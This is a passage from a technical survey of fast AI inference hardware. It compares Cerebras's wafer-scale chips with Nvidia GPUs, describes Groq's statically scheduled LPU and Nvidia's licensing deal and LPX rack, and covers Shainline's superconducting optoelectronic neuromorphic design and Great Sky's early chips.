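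Cerebras's other test is much weaker evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered all 2,500 questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Er presents this as a sevenfold speed-up at comparable accuracy. But the models come from different companies and ran in different software on different days. One may also write many more tokens than the other before it answers, so the test can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the model.

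OpenAI also has a financial interest in Cerebras. It has lent the company $1 billion and holds rights to shares that could give it as much as 12 percent ownership. OpenAI's staff use Ultrafast to diagnose faults while a system is failing and to run several rounds of experiments in a working day instead of one overnight. Those faster experiments could speed up AI research.

### Speed against throughput

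The strongest objection to the wafer is its high price relative to the work it does. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five racks of Blackwell Ultra, the Nvidia GPU generation before Rubin. The racks contain 360 GPUs, or 15 for each wafer, and hold 100 TB of HBM, compared with about 1 TB of memory on the 24 wafers.

The yardstick model shows what this means for output. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory, as Rubin does, and reads it at 8 TB per second. With 100 short conversations on each GPU, every step reads 200 GB and takes 25 milliseconds. At peak ratings, the same budget then buys:

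| | Two CS-3 systems | 30 Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 13 | 3,000 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 2,800 | 40 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 36,000 | 120,000 |

The GPUs produce more than three times as much text in total, but each user of the wafers gets it 70 times as fast. The GPUs' advantage would be larger with long conversations, which don't fit on the two wafers. Long conversations are common. SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 requests from programming agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the longest that Cerebras's public service accepted in May.

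Xie and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, takes at least 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt. Kundu and colleagues found that, even with Cerebras's favourable figures, a rack of Nvidia's B200 GPUs delivered 1.5 to 3 times as many operations per watt and dollar. They assumed a price of $2.5 million for each CS-3, more than five times SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of its parts.

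SemiAnalysis long favored HBM-based machines but has partly changed its view because customers proved willing to pay much more for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast, and in April 2026 SemiAnalysis spent 80 percent of its own AI budget on the fast version. At such prices, a machine that produces fewer tokens can still bring in more revenue.

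Cerebras's largest claim for the CS-4, that it is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs, deserves more caution. Gear Live traces it to one test of an open model with 120 billion weights, in which Cerebras measured more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user. Cerebras did not name the GPU systems it used for comparison. A model of that size also suits its hardware especially well, because at four bits per weight it fits on two wafers. The claim that one wafer has more than 200 times the link bandwidth of a Rubin rack is also lopsided, because it compares bandwidth inside a wafer with bandwidth between GPUs.

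### After the launch

OpenAI's next fast service, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs instead of wafers. Harris (2026) announced it in October in an Nvidia blog post, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, and put its speed at up to eight times that of Astra's standard mode. Harris doesn't give the speed in tokens per second. If standard Astra is as fast as standard Sol, eight times its speed would be about 430 tokens per second, a little over half of Sol's 750 on Cerebras. It would also be more than twice the 200 that Xie, Shan and Chu had given in August as the theoretical limit for Blackwell. OpenAI credits much of the gain to its own models, which helped rewrite the software that runs on the GPUs.

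Cerebras has more orders than it can fill. In November its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said the company lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of Sol Ultrafast, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). The company had $26.1 billion in outstanding orders, most of them from OpenAI, and expected revenue of up to $960 million for the year. It has also signed Microsoft as a customer, and Oracle plans to offer Cerebras's service from 2027.

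Cerebras has begun to combine its wafers with GPUs. Its cloud now processes users' prompts on AMD GPUs, because doing this on the wafers would waste their expensive bandwidth, and generates the answers on the wafers.

The next wafer is in system testing. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to release the CS-5, which uses this wafer, in summer 2027. Cerebras is aiming for 5,000 tokens per second for each user on the largest models. For the CS-6, which has no announced date, it intends to stack DRAM on top of the wafer, as Fractile plans to do with smaller chips. It is also developing a second wafer that would carry data off the first by light, through its face instead of its edge. Both plans depend on bonding two whole wafers together and keeping them aligned as they heat up, and Xie, Nanos and Kan doubt that the technique will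 be ready soon.

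## Groq's processor and its adoption by Nvidia

Cerebras avoids slow links between chips by making one enormous chip. Groq, a company founded by the former Google chip engineer Jonathan Ross, kept its chips at an ordinary size and worked on the links instead. Its language processing unit (LPU) has no HBM, so a model's weights stay in SRAM spread over many chips. The compiler, which turns a neural network into instructions, fixes the clock cycle of every operation and message before the model runs. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the design and hired most of Groq's engineers, and it now sells racks of Groq chips that work alongside its GPUs.

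### A chip that works like an assembly line

Most AI processors repeat one kind of core, which has its own memory, arithmetic circuits and control. Groq's designers instead grouped these parts by function into vertical strips called slices (Abts, Ross and colleagues, *Think Fast*, 2020). Some slices only store data, some only multiply matrices, and others add numbers or rearrange them. Data moves sideways across the chip while instructions move up each slice. When an instruction meets its data, the slice computes a result and sends it on across the chip.

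The belt moves one slice per clock cycle and never stops. To add two numbers, a and b, the chip has to deliver both to the adder in the same cycle. If a is stored one slice farther away, the chip has to start reading it one cycle earlier. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, give the general rule:

start of first instruction + cycles it takes + 1 + slices to cross = start of second instruction + cycles until it takes in its data.

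Suppose a read starts in cycle 100 and takes 5 cycles, its result has to cross 3 slices, and the adder takes in data 2 cycles after its instruction starts. The addition then has to start in cycle 107. The compiler applies this rule to every operation and must also make sure that no two results need the same wire or block of memory at once.

A GPU makes many decisions about data movement and instruction timing while the program runs. Caches keep copies of recently used data, arbiters put competing requests in order, and schedulers start whichever instructions are ready. These circuits save time on average, but they make it hard to predict how long any single step will take. Groq left them out, and on its first chip the circuits that issue instructions take up less than 3 percent of the area. Running ResNet-50, that chip classified images one at a time in under 49 microseconds each, while most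 processors need large batches to run efficiently.

### Messages without negotiation

The compiler's schedule also covers the links between chips. On an ordinary network, a chip sends a request and waits for confirmation before it sends data, and both chips may have to wait for other traffic. Nvidia's engineers point out that these fixed delays hardly matter for large batches but can take longer than the transfer itself when the chips work for one user. Groq's compiler assigns each 320-byte packet a link and a departure time, so the sender transmits without a request and the receiver uses the data in the cycle it arrives. A chip can also send the first part of a result while it computes the rest. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, so the link circuits correct for the drift.

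Fixed timing has other benefits. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the rack can request current from its power regulators before the chips need it, which cuts voltage dips by more than 60 percent. Nvidia also proposes using the chips for quantum error correction, which requires answers within about 10 microseconds. For one type of error-correcting code, Nvidia (2026) measured delays less than a hundredth as long as a GPU's.

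### What the fixed schedule costs

Groq's chip cannot detect a mistake in the schedule. If a number arrives one cycle late, the adder uses whatever value is there at that moment and produces a wrong result. On a GPU, the same delay would only slow the computation.

Good schedules are also hard to find. Yang and colleagues, at Peking and Tsinghua universities, report that Groq first ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 100 tokens per second, and that its engineers then took three months to reach 300 on the same hardware by tuning the schedule. Yang's team built a language in which programmers set a few important times in the schedule and software works out the rest. On a simulated chip of Groq's type, the software scheduled a matrix multiplication of 1,636 blocks with this help, but without it failed to schedule one of 32 blocks within its time limit.

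Fixed schedules also suit changing demand poorly. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, explain that the LPU has no branch instructions, so a compiled program always processes the number of users it was compiled for. They compared 72 first-generation Groq chips with one Nvidia A100 GPU, using a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each:

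| | 72 Groq chips | One A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read a prompt of 1,600 tokens | 4.07 s | 0.10 s |
| Time per new token, one user | 3.0 ms | 11.9 to 13.6 ms |
| Tokens per second, one user | 328 to 336 | 73 to 84 |
| Tokens per second, 32 users with short texts | not possible | 2,144 |

Groq's chips generated each token about four times as fast as the GPU, but the GPU processed the prompt about 40 times as fast because Groq's program took in the prompt one token at a time. The GPU also produced more text in total once it served more than four users. Groq's 72 chips could hold only one full-length conversation.

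The Groq chips were far from their limit. Each token took 3 milliseconds, but even reading the weights one chip after another would have taken only 0.17. Some of the remaining time went to the host processors, which chose each token and broadcast it to the other machines. Larger models needed many more chips. Patel and Singh estimated that a 70-billion-weight Llama model needed about 576 chips in nine racks to generate about 300 tokens per second per user.

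### The licensing deal

By 2025 Groq's hardware was ageing. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in their SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* that the second-generation chip never reached customers because its links could not run at their intended speed. Groq had designed a third generation for Samsung's 4-nanometre process.

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its technology. Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia with other staff. Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. The announcement gave no price, but press reports put it at about $20 billion. Patel and Singh describe the deal as the largest transaction in Nvidia's history.

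Nvidia's deal with Groq combined a licence with job offers, so it did not need a formal merger review. Patel, Xie and Nishball think regulators would probably have blocked an outright purchase because of Nvidia's market share. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Tom's Hardware found no confirmed investigation of the deal as of late August 2026.

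Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of third-generation chips developed by Groq, in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026), the LPX replaced one of Nvidia's own inference chips, the Rubin CPX.

### The yardstick model on an LPX rack

An LPX rack has 16 trays with 16 chips each. Nvidia's product page and Tom's Hardware give these peak figures:

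| | One Groq 3 chip | LPX rack, 256 chips | Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 500 MB | 128 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 40,000 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| Bandwidth between chips | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| One-byte operations per second | 1.2 quadrillion | 315 quadrillion | 1,260 quadrillion |

The LPX rack reads its memory almost 30 times as fast as the GPU rack but holds less than a hundredth as much. The yardstick model's 70 GB of weights fill 140 Groq chips, while one Rubin GPU could hold four copies of the model. The other 116 chips in the rack have 58 GB, enough for the caches of 44 short conversations or the cache of one 128,000-token conversation.

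If the 140 chips take turns, each running its share of the layers, reading the weights takes 0.47 milliseconds per token. One user then gets at most about 2,100 tokens per second, fewer than the 2,800 from two Cerebras wafers. If every layer is instead split across all 140 chips, they can read all the weights in 3.3 microseconds, but they have to synchronise 240 times per token.

Groq's scheduled links matter most in this second arrangement. Tom's Hardware puts the delay between two chips at 350 nanoseconds. Each chip has a direct link to the other 15 in its tray and to one chip in every other tray, so a message needs at most two hops. At 0.7 microseconds each, 240 synchronisations take 168 microseconds, which gives one user about 5,800 tokens per second. In the formula by Davies and colleagues, each synchronisation among 72 Rubin GPUs takes 1.5 microseconds. Changing either the memory or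 the links alone gives these results:

| Hardware | Reading weights | Synchronising | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 51 µs | 360 µs | about 2,440 |
| 140 Groq chips with the GPUs' delay | 3 µs | 360 µs | about 2,750 |
| 72 Rubin GPUs with Groq's delay | 51 µs | 168 µs | about 4,600 |
| 140 Groq chips | 3 µs | 168 µs | about 5,800 |

By this estimate, most of Groq's advantage over a full GPU rack comes from its links rather than its SRAM. The result depends on the assumed GPU delay, and real software runs below the upper limit for both systems.

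### Sharing each token between GPUs and Groq chips

Large models are harder to fit on an LPX rack than the yardstick model. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights would fill 4,000 Groq chips, nearly 16 racks, before storing any conversation. Nvidia therefore divides the work according to the data each part of the model has to read.

Every layer of a language model has two main parts. In the first, called attention, the model compares the current token with the earlier ones by reading the key-value cache. The second, the feed-forward part, multiplies the result by large weight matrices. In a mixture of experts, the experts are in the feed-forward part, along with most of the weights. The division then works as follows:

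1. Rubin GPUs read the user's prompt and store the resulting cache in their HBM.
2. To write a new token, the GPUs run the attention part of the first layer, using the stored cache.
3. The GPUs send the result, a few thousand numbers per token, to the Groq chips that hold the weights for the layer's feed-forward part.
4. The Groq chips multiply these numbers by the weights and send the answer back.
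5. The GPUs start the attention part of the next layer. After the last layer they have a new token, add its data to the cache and begin again.

Each user has a private cache, so batching does little to reduce memory reads during attention. All users share the feed-forward weights, which the Groq chips can keep permanently in SRAM. Moving those weights out of HBM also leaves the GPUs more room for caches. The GPUs' results do not arrive at fixed times, so reprogrammable chips in each LPX tray pass data between the GPUs and the Groq chips, which run on a strict schedule.

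The drawback is the delay each time data crosses between the two groups of chips. In *Should You Split Decode?*, Hadidi (2026) counts 116 crossings per token for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. He estimates that each crossing takes 4 microseconds over a connection outside the rack, or 464 microseconds per token. At 400 tokens per second, a token takes 2,500 microseconds, so the crossings would use about a fifth of the time. Nvidia's stated goal for communication between AI agents is up to 1,500 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). At that speed, the crossings would use about 70 percent of the time.

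Operators can keep both kinds of chip busy by dividing users into two groups, with the GPUs serving one while the Groq chips serve the other. This raises total output but does not shorten the trips between chips for any one user. Speculative decoding helps more because a single pass through the layers can yield several tokens.

Nvidia also offers two arrangements with less traffic between the GPUs and the Groq chips. In one, the GPUs only read the prompt, and the Groq chips write the whole answer. In the other, the Groq chips run a small model that makes the guesses for speculative decoding, and only those guesses are sent to the GPUs.

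### The August 2026 benchmarks

Artificial Analysis published the first outside measurements of an LPX system in August 2026. Running Google's Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, the system generated 3,431 tokens per second after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The next-fastest public service reached 870, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) identifies it as probably a Cerebras CS-3. The LPX system generated 3,382 tokens per second after a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so the longer prompt did not slow it down.

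The comparison favoured Nvidia, though. Tom's Hardware explains that the LPX system handled 50 requests one after another on a private service, while its rivals were also serving other customers. The test shows how fast the LPX can answer a single user, but not how many users it can serve at that speed. The test also compared the LPX system with commercial services, not with a group of Rubin GPUs set up for one user.

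Model size is a bigger limitation. Gemma's weights fit on about 62 Groq chips, and every token uses all the weights. The test therefore doesn't measure performance on mixtures of experts with a trillion or more weights, which are Nvidia's stated reason for combining the two kinds of chip. On stage, Nvidia also showed 10,996 tokens per second on the same model, a figure its speaker called "self-reported".

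### Thirty-five times more per megawatt

Nvidia's best-known claim for the LPX is that, combined with a Vera Rubin rack, it gives up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt. The claim is a projection and holds under these conditions:

| Condition | What Nvidia assumes |
|---|---|
| Compared with | A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin |
| Model | A mixture of experts with a trillion or more weights |
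| Speed | 400 tokens per second for each user |
| Conversation length | 400,000 tokens |

The result of this comparison depends heavily on the speed per user. A GPU's total output collapses as each user's speed nears the hardware's limit, so a comparison close to that limit can produce almost any ratio. Nvidia also made a comparison with Rubin GPUs alone, on a model with 2 trillion weights and conversations of the same length, and reported a three- to fivefold gain. If both claims describe the same conditions, replacing Blackwell with Rubin accounts for a factor of seven to twelve, and the Groq chips account for the rest.

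Even the smaller gain applies only to fast, expensive services. ServeTheHome reports that the fivefold improvement appears at the highest speeds and that total efficiency falls as the Groq chips take on more of the work. GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice for customers who can wait. Hadidi estimates that eight Groq chips draw 3 kilowatts, so the 4,000 chips for a 2-trillion-weight model would draw 1.5 megawatts before counting any GPUs, and an operator would need many customers willing to pay for speed to justify a system of that size.

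Outside researchers have found smaller gains from splitting the layers. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FastAFD*, ran attention on some GPUs in a Blackwell rack and the experts on others. With prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the split produced between 0.99 and 1.17 times as much text per GPU as the best conventional arrangement. The GPUs that held the experts served no users, which cancelled most of the benefit. Fu and colleagues calculate that moving the experts to SRAM chips such as Groq's could raise the ratio to 2.48 under ideal conditions. That ratio is per GPU, so it leaves out the cost and power of the Groq chips.

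Hadidi modelled the same choice for future models and chips on a power budget of 128 kilowatts and found no robust advantage for the split. The Groq chips needed to hold the weights would draw more than the whole budget. He has worked for d-Matrix, which makes a competing chip, though he wrote the paper in his own time. His main target was 20 tokens per second per user and his fastest was 100. The results support the view that GPUs are better at ordinary speeds, but he didn't test the 400 tokens per second in Nvidia's claim.

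### Beside the GPU

Nvidia's decision is strong evidence that GPUs have a weakness, because Nvidia has the most to lose from that conclusion. It paid a reported $20 billion for a design without HBM, caches or hardware scheduling, and dropped one of its own chips to make room for it. Cerebras, which started with a chip that isn't a GPU, made a similar division when it began using AMD's GPUs to read prompts. Both companies found that no single chip they could build was best for every part of inference.

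The LPX addresses only a narrow weakness of GPUs. Nvidia sells it only for inference and still trains and runs models on its GPUs. SemiAnalysis's Patel, Xie and Nishball consider LPUs uneconomical for large-scale service on their own. The LPX can help an AI agent finish a task faster, but it doesn't make it possible to run any kind of network that GPUs can't.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to adopt Groq's processor, which are weak evidence about which design is better. Samsung makes the Groq chips on a process with spare capacity, and they don't need HBM, which is scarce, so Nvidia can sell more chips without using up parts for its GPUs. The LPX also gives Nvidia a product to compete with Cerebras, which had already won OpenAI as a customer.

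Nvidia has an established base of software and customers, which Graphcore lacked. It has extended CUDA, its programming system, to cover the Groq chips. The rack entered full production in August 2026. Nvidia (2026) named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it, and Groq plans to adopt it later for its own cloud service.

Patel, Xie and Nishball expect the next version, the LP35, to be a minor update that adds a four-bit number format. The LP40, planned for the Feynman GPU generation, would use Nvidia's NVLink connections and stack DRAM on the processor, so each chip could hold far more than 500 MB. With enough of that memory, the Groq chips could keep more of the users' caches themselves and depend less on GPUs for each token.

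## Superconducting networks that communicate by light

Groq's compiler can schedule every message in advance because a language model's data takes the same routes for every token. A spiking network is harder to schedule because each neuron fires whenever its combined inputs reach a threshold. Jeffrey Shainline, then a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a design without shared routes, in which every neuron has its own light source and waveguides. Waveguides are strips of transparent material that carry light across a chip. Superconducting circuits, which conduct electricity without resistance when very cold, do the computing.

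Superconducting networks that communicate by light are aimed more openly at AGI than any other proposed AI hardware. *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (Shainline, 2020) describes hardware with as many neurons as the human cortex, running 30,000 times faster. Shainline defines general intelligence as the ability to take in many kinds of knowledge and combine them into a coherent picture of the world. This definition is narrower than the ability to do all human intellectual work, and it makes communication central.

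### The case for light

Shainline argues that the brain's many specialised groups of neurons have to combine their results quickly, so a signal should need only a few steps to get from any neuron to any other. In a randomly wired network where each neuron has k connections, a signal reaches about k neurons after one step and k² after two. Each neuron therefore needs about 1,000 connections for a signal to reach a million neurons in two steps, and about 10,000 for it to reach 100 million. Neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, have about 10,000 connections each.

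Ordinary chips can't provide that many direct connections. A transistor has to charge every wire it drives, so it can't supply thousands of others at once. Chips use a shared network of switches instead, and a neuron may have to wait to send a spike. The waits are short when few neurons fire, but they grow when many fire together, as happens during bursts in the brain. Shainline concludes that the more neurons and synapses share a network, the less often each neuron can fire.

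One superconducting circuit can usually drive only two others directly. With superconducting wires alone, each neuron would therefore need 999 splitters, arranged in ten stages, to reach 1,000 destinations.

Light does not have to charge a waveguide, and a waveguide can branch many times. Each extra destination needs more photons, and long routes lose some of them, but signals do not delay one another. Light also carries signals between racks of GPUs, though over shared cables, and the stacked design in *The Dimensionality Gap* relies on it too.

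Shainline compares his design with a published estimate for a wafer of electrical neurons. The last two rows follow from his figures:

| Per 300-millimetre wafer | Electrical neurons | Optical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 250 million | 1 million |
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest firing rate | 10 per second | 20 million per second |
| Synaptic signals per second, at most | 2.5 trillion | 20,000 trillion |
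| Wafers for 10 billion neurons | 40 | 10,000 |

The optical wafer could carry 8,000 times as many signals. But a brain's neurons fire less than once per second on average, so the electrical wafers could run a cortex at human speed, apart from the bursts, and would need far less silicon. Hala Point's links also have ample capacity for spikes at the brain's pace. Shainline calls the shared network the main obstacle to AGI with electrical wiring, but his comparison supports only the weaker claim that light becomes necessary when a very large spiking network has to run thousands of times faster than a brain.

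### From one photon to the next spike

*Circuit designs for superconducting optoelectronic loop neurons* (2018) names the device after the loops of superconducting wire that store its signals. A signal passes through it in five steps:

1. A photon hits the synapse's detector, a thin superconducting wire with a current running through it. The photon's energy briefly destroys the superconductivity in a short stretch of the wire and forces the current into a neighbouring circuit.
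2. The current arrives at a Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. A small current crosses the barrier without resistance. Above a critical value, the junction emits a series of tiny, identical pulses.
3. The pulses add current to a superconducting loop. A separate, steady current through the junction determines how much one photon adds, so it acts as the synapse's weight. The current in the loop fades at a rate the designer chooses, much as the membrane potential does in a Loihi 2 neuron.
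4. Other loops add up the currents from many synapses. They play the part of dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell collects its inputs.
5. When the total reaches a threshold, an amplifier switches on a tiny silicon light-emitting diode (LED). Its photons spread through the waveguides to the neuron's synapses on other neurons.

In Shainline's design, light only signals that a neuron has fired, and the electronics apply the synaptic weight after detecting it, so in principle one photon per synapse is enough. Most other optical neural networks store a weight by dimming the light, so they need a brighter signal. The synapse can also learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, using one photon from each of the two neurons it joins.

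A neuron can fire again after 50 nanoseconds. Josephson junctions work about a thousand times faster, which leaves time for elaborate processing between spikes.

### Why it runs at 4 kelvin

The machine has to run at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), the temperature of liquid helium, for its detectors and Josephson junctions to superconduct. The cold could also let a factory make the LEDs from silicon, the same material as the rest of the wafer. Silicon emits light very poorly at room temperature, so makers of optical chips usually bring in light from a separate laser. Near 4 kelvin, however, certain defects in silicon glow when current flows through them. Shainline thinks a silicon light source as simple as a transistor would be the most valuable benefit of running cold.

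Cooling takes a lot of energy. To remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin and release it into a room at 300 kelvin, a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts. Real ones need much more, and Shainline assumes 1,000 watts. He argues that the detectors alone make up for this, because a superconducting detector needs only one photon to register a signal, while a comparable detector at room temperature needs several thousand.

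### The energy estimates with cooling included

The earliest estimate, in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Circuits for Neuromorphic Computing* (Shainline, Buckley and colleagues, 2017), was 20 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule) per synaptic event. That is about a million times less than in conventional chips of the time, such as TrueNorth, which used 22 picojoules. Cooling increases the energy use a thousandfold, which reduces the advantage to about a thousand times. The estimate also depends on efficient light sources. A near-infrared photon carries about 0.16 attojoules, so to stay within 20 attojoules, the LED would have to turn almost 1 percent of its power into light that reaches a detector, even if nothing else used any energy.

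In 2020 Shainline assumed an efficiency of one part in 10,000. At that efficiency, a wafer with a million neurons gives off 1 watt, and 10,000 wafers give off 10 kilowatts. Cooling raises the total to 10 megawatts, about as much as a supercomputer used at the time. Dividing by the speed-up of 30,000 gives about 330 watts for activity at human speed, or 17 times what a brain uses.

One watt per wafer is enough only if most neurons are quiet. Shainline specifies light pulses of 10,000 photons, which carry about 1 femtojoule. At his assumed efficiency, the LED uses 10 picojoules per pulse, so one microwatt per neuron allows 100,000 pulses per second. That is 1/200 of the neuron's top rate, equivalent to a nerve cell firing about three times per second. Shainline also says every neuron could fire at its top rate at once without delays. The waveguides might allow that, but a brain-sized system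 would then draw 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

If each pulse serves 1,000 synapses, a synaptic event takes 10 femtojoules, or 10 picojoules with cooling. Hala Point uses 6.8. At this efficiency, the cold machine would therefore be much faster than Intel's but would save no energy per event. The result depends almost entirely on the LEDs:

| Efficiency of the light source | Heat from 10,000 wafers | Power including cooling |
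|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Shainline's target) | 1 kW | 1 MW |
| 1 in 10,000 (his estimate for 2020) | 10 kW | 10 MW |
| 1 in 2 million (measured in NIST's first link) | 2 MW | 2 GW |

The first and last rows assume that the LEDs account for nearly all the power.

### From a wafer to a brain-sized system

Waveguides take up far more room than copper wires because light needs a channel of roughly its own wavelength. Shainline spaces them 1.5 micrometres apart and estimates the number of neurons on a wafer as

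N = 2√2 × r² × (p ÷ (w × k))²,

where r is the wafer's radius, p the number of layers of waveguides, w their spacing and k the number of connections per neuron. With six layers and 1,000 connections, N is about a million, roughly the number in a bumblebee's brain.

Because k is squared, neurons with more connections quickly fill the wafer. Shainline's target is a cortex of 10 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, but he calculates its size from wafers whose neurons have 1,000:

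| Connections per neuron | Neurons per wafer | Wafers for 10 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,020,000 | 9,800 |
| 7,000 | 20,800 | 480,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 980,000 |

Fitting a million neurons on a wafer would take 42 layers of waveguides if each neuron had 7,000 connections, the average that *The Dimensionality Gap* assumes for the brain. Shainline notes that a more detailed analysis may show that more than six layers are needed, but his plan still assumes 10,000 wafers.

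He would cut the wafers into octagons and stack them in columns, with liquid helium flowing between them. LEDs on one wafer would shine through the helium onto detectors on the next, with up to 100 million links between each pair of wafers. Another 11,500 links along each of four edges would join neighbouring columns. Bundles of optical fibre would run through the square gaps between the octagonal columns to distant parts of the machine. With six wafers in a column, each wafer would get about 167,000 outgoing fibres, or one for every six neurons. Long-distance fibres are similarly scarce in the brain.

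The cortex-sized machine would fit in a cube about two metres on each side. It could grow much larger, because light travels about 10 metres through glass in the 50 nanoseconds between two spikes. Slower rhythms could coordinate neurons across a data centre. Shainline points out that a large chip factory, which processes 10,000 wafers per day, could make several such systems per year. Each system would need 480,000 wafers, or 48 days of the factory's output.

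### What NIST built

NIST researchers built the parts of such a network separately. They put a silicon LED, a waveguide and a single-photon detector on one chip and sent light from the LED to the detector with an efficiency of 1 in 2 million. They also built a superconducting amplifier to drive an LED, because LEDs need a much higher voltage than the millivolt or so that superconducting circuits normally produce. The amplifier was on one chip and the LED and detector were on another. A third device used two layers of waveguides to connect ten inputs to ten outputs through 100 connections.

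In 2022 NIST announced a circuit that joins a single-photon detector to a Josephson junction and behaves much like a biological synapse, and suggested that such circuits might one day run 100,000 times faster than the brain. *Superconducting optoelectronic networks for neuromorphic supercomputing* (Shainline, 2024) adds light-receiving dendrites and synapses with their own memory to the list of working parts, but the list doesn't include a complete neuron that detects light, adds up its inputs and emits light from the same chip.

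### Great Sky and the fusion data

Shainline left NIST and founded Great Sky in Boulder, Colorado, in late 2024. *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026) reports that Great Sky raised $14 million and planned to begin delivering chips later in 2026. That is a small sum for a chip company, and Fractile raised about fifty times as much in November.

*Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* (Shainline, 2026), an article from May, describes three wafers that the company had designed in the previous year. A chip from the first classified up to 10 million small images per second. One from the second classified more than a million spoken words per minute, roughly what 7,000 people say in that time. The third wafer had a reprogrammable chip with 1,008 adjustable parameters, the counterpart of weights.

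In October 2026 Great Sky and three US fusion and physics laboratories announced a test on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego used for fusion research. Tokamaks use magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas that can become unstable within a fraction of a second. The "super intelligence" in the title of Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) is the US government's current term for AI of any kind.

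The chip sorted anomalies in recorded measurements and predicted disruptions, in which the magnetic fields suddenly lose hold of the plasma. It also predicted sawtooth instabilities, in which heat repeatedly builds up and collapses in the plasma's core, from data that Google DeepMind's simulator TORAX generated. According to the company's release in Business News This Week, the recordings contained a million samples per second and the chip easily kept up.

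Great Sky's release does not include a neuron count, accuracy figures or a comparison with other hardware. Shainline called the chip the company's largest to date, so it probably has at least 1,008 parameters, the number in the chip he described in May. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that a scientific paper is in preparation.

At two operations per parameter, this network, with its 1,008 parameters, needs about 2 billion operations per second to process a million samples per second. A Rubin GPU can do almost 9 million times as many. The difficulty is answering each sample before the next one arrives a microsecond later. A GPU takes longer than that just to launch an operation, a delay that also limited the speed of the cortex simulations. A superconducting chip avoids this delay, but so does a small network wired into an ordinary reprogrammable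 chip, and Great Sky has not published a comparison with one.

Great Sky promised a December demonstration of a chip with a network ten times larger. ExecutiveGov reports a later schedule, with a demonstration at Brookhaven in early 2027 and use at DIII-D later that year. As of 5 December 2026, Great Sky had not announced the larger chip.

Great Sky's latest news, dated 1 December, is a manufacturing partnership with imec, a Belgian chip research centre. Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips* reports that imec has also invested in the company. The two will try to combine superconducting circuits with ordinary silicon transistors for programming and control, aiming first for proof-of-concept chips.

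### The distance to the plan

Shainline expects to reach about 100 million parameters in roughly three years by printing smaller circuits and linking several chips. That is 100,000 times as many as on the chip he described in May, so the promised tenfold increase would be the first of five needed to get there. He then plans to build a single wafer with 40 billion parameters.

Memory limits these wafers as it limits Cerebras's. Each synapse in a superconducting network is a physical circuit that stores one weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 70 billion synapses. The planned wafer would hold about 40 billion weights, roughly as many as Cerebras's WSE-3 holds at one byte each, and the yardstick model would need two of either wafer. The superconducting wafer could use all its weights at the same time, while only a small part of the WSE-3 works on any given layer of the model. To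 fit 40 billion weights, each would have less than 2 square micrometres of wafer. The design from 2020, with a million neurons and 1,000 connections each, had room for only a billion synapses. Shainline expects to make up the difference partly by stacking several layers of junctions and detectors, which Great Sky has yet to demonstrate at that scale.

The stored weights are precise enough for AI. Shainline reports that a memory circuit of four Josephson junctions can store up to about 12 bits and that a program can set it in a nanosecond. The circuit stores the weight as a current that circulates without loss, so it uses no power to hold the weight. The chip must stay cold, because the current dies out if it warms up.

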